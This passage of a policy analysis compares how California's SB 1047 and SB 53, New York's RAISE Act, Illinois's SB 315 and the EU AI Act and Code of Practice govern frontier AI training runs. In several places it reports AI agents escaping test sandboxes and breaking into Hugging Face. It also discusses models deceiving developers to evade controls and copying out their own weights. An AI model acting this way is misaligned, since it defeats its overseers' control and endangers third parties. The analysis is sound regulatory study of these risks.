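The maximum fine for a first violation fell from 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it. If that computing power cost $120 million, the maximum would be $12 million, or $36 million for a repeat violation. Fines could apply only from 2026. According to a mirror of the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener made significant amendments on 15 August in response to industry advice, including one that removed the Frontier Model Division.

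Under the final bill, if a company had started a training run without a protocol, the attorney general could have asked a court, before any harm occurred, to order the company to write one and perhaps to stop training until it did. But developers would not have had to tell the state about a planned run, so this power depended on someone noticing the violation in time. The attorney general might have learned of a missing protocol only from an employee, whom the bill would have protected from retaliation, or from the records that cluster operators would have had to keep.

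### What the final bill required during training

The final version of SB 1047 did not require developers to predict a model's capabilities in the safety protocol. A developer could comply by explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities, without estimating whether the tests would find any. It also did not have to state when it expected a model to cross a threshold, or compare its earlier expectations with results.

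Developers would still have found some private forecasting hard to avoid, because their security had to suit the model's risks, which they could only estimate before training. But the bill did not require them to write that estimate down, so neither an auditor nor the public would have had a forecast to check.

Cybersecurity and the ability to shut down the run clearly had to be in place from the first day of training. The developer also had to implement the protections it promised in its protocol. The bill did not specifically require it to filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model at intervals or monitor the model's behavior during training. A developer could have promised all three, or promised much less and defended its protocol as reasonable.

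The bill required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown and to describe when they would do so, but it let them choose the conditions, which weakened the requirement. For example, if a protocol called for a shutdown after a dangerous test result but scheduled no tests until training ended, that condition could not have led to a shutdown during training.

The bill also barely addressed containment of the model itself. The February draft had required protection against the "inadvertent release or escape" of the weights, but the June amendments cut those words from the cybersecurity duty. The remaining duty was mainly to keep outsiders away from the model. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's own agents got out during a test. The duties that applied before a model was used might not have covered such a test, because they exempted reasonable evaluation. The attorney general would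 probably have had to rely on the general duty to take other appropriate measures, on promises in OpenAI's protocol, or on the duty to report incidents.

### Objections and replies

The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

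Opponents doubted that anyone could know a model's risks before it existed. With the exemption gone, developers no longer had to certify that a future model was harmless, which resolved the original objection. But the Chamber of Commerce also objected that companies would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses. The final bill did not fully solve that problem, because developers had to plan protections against risks they could not yet measure. The committee's analysis cited the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that rules should be ready in advance because new capabilities are hard to predict. That argument supports requiring developers to prepare, such as by building a shutdown mechanism, more strongly than it supports penalizing them for preparing against the wrong danger.

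Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worried about an early draft that defined shutdown to include all copies and derivatives. The Chamber argued that this would make it harder to release weights. In response, the committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, and the final bill extended this limit to copies of the model itself. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown mechanism into their hardware, so a downloaded model would not contain a kill switch. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a supporters' campaign page about an earlier draft, says that a developer could still release a model openly after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities.

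That settled the question of shutdown but left open who was responsible for modified copies. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned, until the fine-tuning used 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of GPT-4, which is 65 million times as many. Fine-tuning could therefore remove a safeguard while using far too little compute to shift responsibility away from the original developer.

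The final bill did not clearly solve this problem. Its definition of a derivative included copies with less fine-tuning than the threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded the cheap modifications that worried the committee. The developer would still have had to explain in its protocol how it tested for later modifications. This was one of the bill's most useful pre-training requirements for open models, because a developer who expected users to remove safeguards could still have changed the training data.

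The Chamber also warned of harsh penalties, including possible criminal liability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), after the final amendments in August the bill no longer contained criminal violations, and developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat. This fairly answers the concern about fines, but courts could still order a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before a critical harm occurred, and an order that stopped a large training run could cost a company more than a fine.

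Other critics said the bill would harm competition and innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it would entrench the largest companies and discourage new developers of frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and start-up founder, wrote that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). The committee replied that the duties were not onerous, because they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train and largely matched what companies already claimed to do. It also stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. The cost threshold protected small start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer would have had to build its whole safety system before training its first covered model, while an established company could adapt its existing one.

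### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers should adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His objections were mainly about which systems the bill covered.

Governor Newsom argued that a threshold of cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill's fixed cost condition left it open to this criticism. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* described an earlier definition that also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators later removed that part, which made it easier for developers to know whether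 the bill applied but left out efficient smaller models. Even the earlier definition would probably have missed a small model that was dangerous in only one field.

Newsom also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards and policies mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the disclosure duties well but understates the security and shutdown requirements, which applied whatever a developer's policy said.

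The message did not directly criticise the decision to impose duties before training. But a rule that depends on where people use a system is hard to apply at that stage, because a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer may not yet know who will buy it. The bill's critical harms could also come from a stolen model or one that never left the laboratory, and a rule limited to high-risk deployments would not cover either case.

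Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not explain what this would involve, but it sounds like a study of how quickly abilities are growing and where they are heading, which would help legislators set a threshold. The final bill would not have made developers supply that kind of information, because the Legislature had removed the bill's only requirement to forecast capabilities and had never required developers to forecast when dangerous abilities would arrive.

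Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). Newsom said he would work with Li and other experts on new guardrails. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the requirement to publish a safety framework but dropped the requirement to have one in place before training a first frontier model.

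## State frontier AI laws after the SB 1047 veto

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models to draw up a different policy, and SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

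The three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report to the state, but it decides most of the framework's content. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding bills won little support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that all three laws use in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

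### When each duty falls due

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat much of the wording of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), so the duties differ mainly in their dates and deadlines.

| When | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
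| Before developing a model in the state | Nothing | File a disclosure statement, renewed every two years | File a disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| At all times | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| During internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same |
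| By the day of release | Publish a transparency report | Same | Same |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Most of these duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalties in the last row apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train a frontier model, fail to report a critical safety incident and face no fine under any of the three laws.

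The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which all three statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it can cover events during training.

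The duty to report incidents also applies during training, but the threshold depends on the incident. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. But they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that finds such deception during training must report it to the state without waiting for the model's release.

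### What a developer must file before a run

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring something of developers before training. In both states, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. An established developer must therefore have a current statement on file before it starts training its next model in New York in 2027.

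The statement lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and contact people, and contains almost nothing about its models. It doesn't have to mention a planned run, the computing power, the expected capabilities or the safeguards, and one filing can cover several runs. The developer also pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. After notice and a hearing, New York can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, which would come to $131,000 over the 131-day run in the earlier example. Illinois's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the same text, sets the same daily amount.

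A newcomer may not have to do even this before its first training run, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when training begins. Illinois's definition also omits the words "intends to use", which California and New York include, so a company training its first very large model could argue that it has no duties there until the model passes 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 does not require companies to file anything before training a model. It mentions the time before training only in an instruction to the state's Department of Technology, which recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether companies can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" that the law will cover them.

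The duty to have a framework indirectly affects the start of a training run. An established large developer must already have a framework in force, and it applies to the developer's next model too. SB 53 gives newcomers no grace period, so a company with enough revenue to count as a large developer must write its framework before it starts training. But a framework can satisfy the statute without mentioning the decision to train.

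New York could require more of developers without a new statute. An office within its Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, including additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could probably require developers to report planned training runs, as the federal government proposed in 2024. It would have a weaker basis for requiring particular safeguards or delaying a run.

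### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

These laws affect training most strongly by holding companies to their own safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for a civil penalty, and the New York and Illinois laws contain the same rule.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to begin pretraining a new model until outside experts have tried and failed to steal the previous model's weights. No state requires this test, but because the company promised it, starting the run without it breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue before anyone has been harmed.

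The company chooses whether to make such a promise. A framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security and incident response, but the decision to start training isn't one of them. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company can do this by testing finished models, so the framework doesn't need a capability forecast.

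It also matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq. The statutes don't clearly settle whether the company's separate Preparedness Framework also counts. An attorney general could argue that it does, because the statutes define a framework broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. OpenAI could reply that the duty applies only to the document it published to satisfy the law.

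The promise also needs firm wording to be enforceable. A court can test a company's commitment that it "will not train" a model without a safeguard, but a company that says it "may consider pausing" can keep training and still comply. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which gives its attorney general somewhat more to enforce than California's version does.

Even for a clear violation, the maximum penalty is small compared with the cost of a training run. At $1.59 per chip-hour, the price in the earlier example, 20,000 chips cost about $763,000 a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than the cost of leaving those chips idle for two days. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million. An attorney general might count each day of an unlawful run as a separate violation,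 but the statute doesn't specify whether that is allowed. The final version of SB 1047 would have expressly let the attorney general ask a court to stop the run, but SB 53 does not.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If a company tells reporters that it has finished its security tests when it hasn't, it can face a penalty even if its framework never mentioned those tests. The rule is less useful against broken promises, because a promise that the company intended to keep was not a false statement when the company made it. The laws also exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

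### Dropping a promise before a run

Suppose the company with the security test plans to start its training run on 10 March, but the test is late. On 2 March its managers delete the promise from the framework, and the run starts on time. All three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification for it, so the company has until 1 April, about three weeks into the run, to disclose the deletion.

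The attorney general could argue that during those three weeks the company was training in breach of its published policy and misleading the public about its compliance, because its website still showed the old framework. The company would answer that the 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. The company probably has the better reading of the duty to follow the framework, but its position on misleading the public is weaker, especially if it kept pointing customers to the old text.

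A company can avoid the dispute by publishing the change to its framework the day before it starts training. The laws require a justification but set no standard for it, so "our competitors are not waiting for this test" might be enough. No official has to approve the change. A company that starts training first and amends the framework afterwards is in a worse position, because it broke its promise while the promise was still in force.

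The publication rule still makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, because employees, customers and legislators can compare the two versions and judge the explanation. But a legal duty gives little protection against a company determined to train if the company can remove that duty the day before it applies. A waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect would solve much of this problem, but none of the three laws has one.

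### Internal use and unreleased weights

A framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the developer's oversight. These provisions apply even to a model that never goes on sale.

The statutes don't define extensive internal use, so the developer decides what counts. A developer might set the threshold at 1,000 employees using the model, or at the point when the model starts writing code for its successor. It also decides how to assess the risk and how much to accept. Its reports to the state summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so their value depends on how often and how thoroughly it assesses that risk.

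California lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one, but New York requires its office to agree to the change. None of these summaries are public. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

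"Internal use" may not include training. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately, which suggests that a model practising tasks in a training environment is in development rather than in use. If so, the developer would still have to manage the risks of training under the general parts of its framework, but could leave them out of the quarterly summaries. This could matter for agents that reach other computers during training.

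A framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A model's weights are unreleased from the first day of training, so this is the clearest safeguard in the three laws that applies during training.

The laws set no minimum level of security. SB 1047 would have required protection suited to the model's risks, including attacks by governments. Under SB 53, a company could say that it limits access to the weights and logs every transfer, without claiming that this would stop a foreign intelligence service. It would then have to keep only those measures in place. It may also redact details that would help an attacker, which is reasonable but leaves the public unable to judge how strong the security is.

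The ten topics do not include filtering dangerous material out of the training data or testing at intervals during the training run. A developer may include both in its framework as ways of managing catastrophic risk, but it must then carry them out until it amends the framework.

### Who checks whether developers comply

California depends largely on people outside the government to notice violations of SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will therefore rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

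The whistleblower rules partly address this objection. California and Illinois protect employees who handle critical safety risks when they report a reasonable belief that their company has broken the law, including by breaking its own framework. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. A safety engineer could use it to report that a training run had started without a promised test. But an engineer who only maintains the chips may have to rely on general employment law, and SB 53's final text does not cover contractors.

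Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of SB 53 also included yearly audits, starting in 2030.

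The audit will probably make broken promises much easier to discover, but it may come too late to affect the run, because a company could start and finish the 131-day run between two audits. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework but has no duty to judge whether the framework was strict enough. If the company had removed the security test on 9 March, the auditor could confirm that it published the change properly.

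In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably than Americans for Responsible Innovation does. They see it as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They also want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

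How detailed a framework must be still seems to be an open question. The answer will affect how much an attorney general can enforce, since a vague framework is hard to violate. California has given no agency general power to write rules on this, so the detail may have to come from lawsuits or a new statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three depend heavily on information that the developer supplies.

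### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress could replace parts of this system. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, but would leave much other state regulation in place.

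A federal law's effect on training would depend on which state duties it kept. If it kept the duty to follow a published framework, companies' promises about training would remain enforceable, but they would still be weak if companies could amend them freely. If it overrode the state rules on development without equivalent replacements, it could remove the requirements that come closest to regulating training, such as New York's disclosure statement and the protection of unreleased weights. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

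A second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House as H.R. 9925. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* on 27 July that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Congress had therefore not enacted either proposal by then.

One of President Trump's executive orders aims to block state AI laws, but Mondaq reported that it had not displaced the states' rules on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously and that its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from Trump. A later executive order adopts a safety standard for frontier AI and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under it. The standard is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to do anything before training.

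Amodei has proposed a risk assessment before training, which the state laws do not require. If a statute required the assessment directly, a company could not remove the duty by rewriting its safety framework.

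## The EU's duties across a model's lifecycle

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risk during development, and the Code of Practice explains how they can do this. American states instead let each large developer decide how to manage the risks of training, then hold it to its own framework. The EU duties begin with the training run, but companies have to prepare for some of them earlier.

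### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to the provider of any general-purpose model. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

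Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights.

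Two recitals, explanatory passages in the Act's preamble, deal with timing. Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Under Recital 115, they should ensure adequate cybersecurity over the same period, "if appropriate". Courts use recitals to interpret a statute, but recitals can't create duties on their own. The case for a duty during training therefore depends on reading Article 55 in light of these recitals, as the Commission does in its guidelines.

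### When the lifecycle begins

The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run". This excludes everything the provider does before that run, which usually includes running small experiments, choosing data, reserving chips and designing sandboxes. Later development by the same provider is part of the same lifecycle.

Article 55's duties therefore apply across the model's lifecycle, and none formally applies before training. Even so, a company has to prepare for some of them in advance, because it needs a working system to encrypt the model's weights from the first day and has to write any early tests before it can run them. The duties give companies less reason to filter their training data. A company that leaves the virology papers in the data breaks no rule at that point, but once the run starts, the Commission can ask whether the company's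 safeguards are adequate as a whole.

The guidelines also state that a provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model meets the condition for that category, namely capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model has no such capabilities after one day of training, so a company could argue that Article 55 applies only once training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, on day 12 of the run in the earlier example. The Commission would probably respond by pointing to the word "entire" in both recitals.

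### What the Code requires during training

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments, most of them divided into measures. Its safety and security chapter does not define when the lifecycle starts, but signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's starting point should therefore apply.

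| Part of the Code | Required | Optional | Illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2, lighter evaluations | Tests at appropriate trigger points throughout the lifecycle | Choice of trigger points, with reasons | Time, training compute, stage of development |
| Measure 4.2, decision to proceed | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable | Choice of criteria, with reasons | None |
| Measure 5.1, safety mitigations | Appropriate mitigations that are robust against attack | Choice of mitigations | Data filtering, output filters, training the model to refuse requests, gradual release |
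| Commitment 6, security | Protection that meets a stated security goal | Adding protection in stages; equivalent substitutes for listed measures | Virtual machines as sandboxes |

Under Measure 1.2, a company planning 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining could test the model seven times during the run, once after every 10²⁵ FLOP. It could instead define its trigger points by stage of development and test only once, when pretraining ends. The Code mentions both kinds of trigger, but the AI Office could object that a single test is not "appropriate" if the model might become dangerous halfway through.

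The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, which normally involve independent outside evaluators and, for most risks, at least 20 business days of work. Signatories must do a full assessment before they place the model on the market, and earlier if the lighter tests give them reason to.

The Code reduces some duties, such as outside evaluation, if a model is at least as safe as a reference model that the company already understands well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must run these benchmarks, so it cannot claim this relief before the model exists. Early drafts of SB 1047 made a similar comparison using predicted scores.

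Measure 4.2 is the Code's strongest rule for a training run in progress. Signatories will "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before continuing. The final version of SB 1047 had no express rule like this.

Measure 4.2 applies more naturally once a company has a test result to act on. Read literally, it could also apply before training, since a company that starts a run is proceeding with development. But that reading doesn't fit the Code's timetable, because signatories don't have to complete a full assessment, in which they decide whether the risk is acceptable, until shortly before release. A company that schedules no tests until the end of pretraining may never have a reason to stop during it. Each company also writes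 its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them and include a safety margin.

Samwald and colleagues list data filtering first among eight examples of safety mitigations under Measure 5.1. Their example is filtering out text that could teach a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Since these are only examples, a signatory can keep virology papers in its training data if its other safeguards are strong enough.

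That choice is harder to defend for a company that plans to publish its weights, because the Code's standard for mitigations depends on how the company will release the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the company's output filters and fine-tune away most other safeguards. Data filtering may be the only example on the list that is robust enough for such a company, and the company would have to work that out before pretraining.

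Commitment 6 requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Signatories must also cover any other attackers they expect, which could include states. SB 53 sets no such minimum.

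An appendix lists what the security measures must achieve. For unreleased weights, signatories must keep a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypt the weights and restrict physical access to data centres. They must check training data for signs of tampering and reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights, for example by running it in a sandbox. A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The final version of SB 1047 contained no specific duty to stop a model from copying out its own weights.

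The Code allows companies to add security in stages as a model becomes more capable. This lowers the cost of the early part of a training run, but the company must notice new capabilities in time, and it can't wait until the middle of the run to start building the protections that take longest.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The comparison applies to a single version of a model, so a company could argue that its unfinished model is exempt until it is more capable than the best open one. A thief would gain little at first from weights that are worse than free ones, but could continue training the stolen model. The AI Office would probably resist the company's argument, since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

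### A first-time provider's timetable

A company that has never built a model with systemic risk can begin training before it has a safety framework. Suppose it settles its compute plan on day 0 and starts training on day 7, using the same model and chips as in the earlier example.

| Day | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company fixes its compute plan and learns that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
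| 7 | Pretraining starts | Begin continuous risk management, on the Commission's reading |
| 14 | Run is 7 days old | Have notified the Commission |
| 18 | Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Manage risk continuously, even if Article 55 applies only above the threshold |
| 42 | Run is 35 days old | Have confirmed its framework |
| 49 | Run is 42 days old | Have given the AI Office the unredacted framework |
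| 91 | Pretraining ends | Continue risk management |
| Two weeks before release | | Have confirmed its framework, if this date comes before day 42 |
| Release | | Have completed the full assessment and normally have given the AI Office a report on the model |

Under the Act, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and the Code then allows it four more weeks to confirm the framework by completing its internal approvals. By day 42 the chips have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 40% of pretraining. The company must manage the model's risks throughout those 35 days of training, but it may not yet have an approved document that sets out when it will test the model, how much risk it accepts and what it will do if the model reaches a dangerous tier.

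Whether a company must confirm its framework before training starts depends on how early it plans the run. If it notifies the Commission on day 0, it must confirm the framework by day 28, three weeks into the run. If it fixes its compute plan 60 days before the run, it must notify the Commission at least 46 days before the run and confirm the framework at least 18 days before.

The same is true for any company that learns more than six weeks ahead that its model will cross the threshold, as most developers of very large models should. The gap mainly helps companies that plan late or can claim they did.

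The separate deadline, two weeks before release, matters most for models that cross the threshold late. Suppose a company learns on day 80 that extra training will take a smaller model past 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the Commission by day 94 and would normally have until day 122 to confirm its framework. But to release the model on day 110, it must confirm the framework by day 96.

An established signatory must keep its existing framework up to date. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how it expects to develop models over the next year. It must do so sooner if it has reason to believe the framework will become inadequate, for instance because a planned change in how it develops models could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable. Since a company may learn of such a change while it is still planning a training run, this may be the closest the Code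 comes to giving the largest developers a duty before training.

### The copyright policy

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. That lifecycle formally begins with pretraining, but copyright law regulates copying, and a company copies most of its training data earlier, when it collects it.

EU copyright law lets rightsholders reserve their works from most commercial data mining. In practice, a company needs a copyright policy when it starts collecting data, before any duty on systemic risk applies. If its crawler copies reserved works, a policy adopted when training begins can't undo the copying. The company can still delete the works before training, but removing their influence afterward would probably mean retraining the model. A provider can use one policy for all its models, so an established company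 should already have one.

The copyright policy is therefore the EU duty that most directly affects the choice of training data, but it does little for safety. A company with permission to use every virology paper in its collection could train on all of them and still comply with the policy.

### OpenAI's framework compared with the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, but OpenAI applies the processes in this document to models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", which excludes models still in pretraining. The internal cases concern only the risk that a model gets around oversight.

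OpenAI's language on lighter tests is also less firm than the Code's. The company "may from time to time" conduct them. Triggers could include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, but the document mentions none based on training compute or the stage of training. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve continued development. This implies that development depends on the assessment, but OpenAI does not expressly commit to stopping a training run.

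The section on security is closer to the Code. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outside connections by default. Two months after OpenAI published the document, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the sandboxing was inadequate in at least one setting.

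These differences don't prove that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the full framework, which the AI Office can see, may contain firmer commitments than the public summary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of model. But the public can't tell from the *Frontier Governance Framework* whether OpenAI tests its models during pretraining as the Code requires.

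### Signatories and other providers

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the Code had 26 signatories at the start and that Meta had refused to sign. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the September list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

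A provider that doesn't sign the Code needs its own evidence that it complies with the AI Act. If its model has systemic risk, it must show that it evaluates the model, manages the risks throughout the lifecycle, reports serious incidents and maintains adequate security. The Code's framework deadline and Measure 4.2 do not bind it.

The Code may still influence how the AI Office judges such a provider. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own text.

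### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps, as well as issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

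One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other was for detailed summaries of training content and information on how companies comply with copyright rules. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. None of the reported topics is specific to a training run, though the security questions could cover one. A request does not mean a company has broken the law, but a company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

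The Commission also had to respond to cases in which agents escaped from tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those measures apply to models on the market and would not stop a training run. Regnier also said the Commission could demand that companies reduce risks, which might include changes to how they train a model.

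Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the Commission's new powers. But some legal experts think the Act covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their view, because it excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

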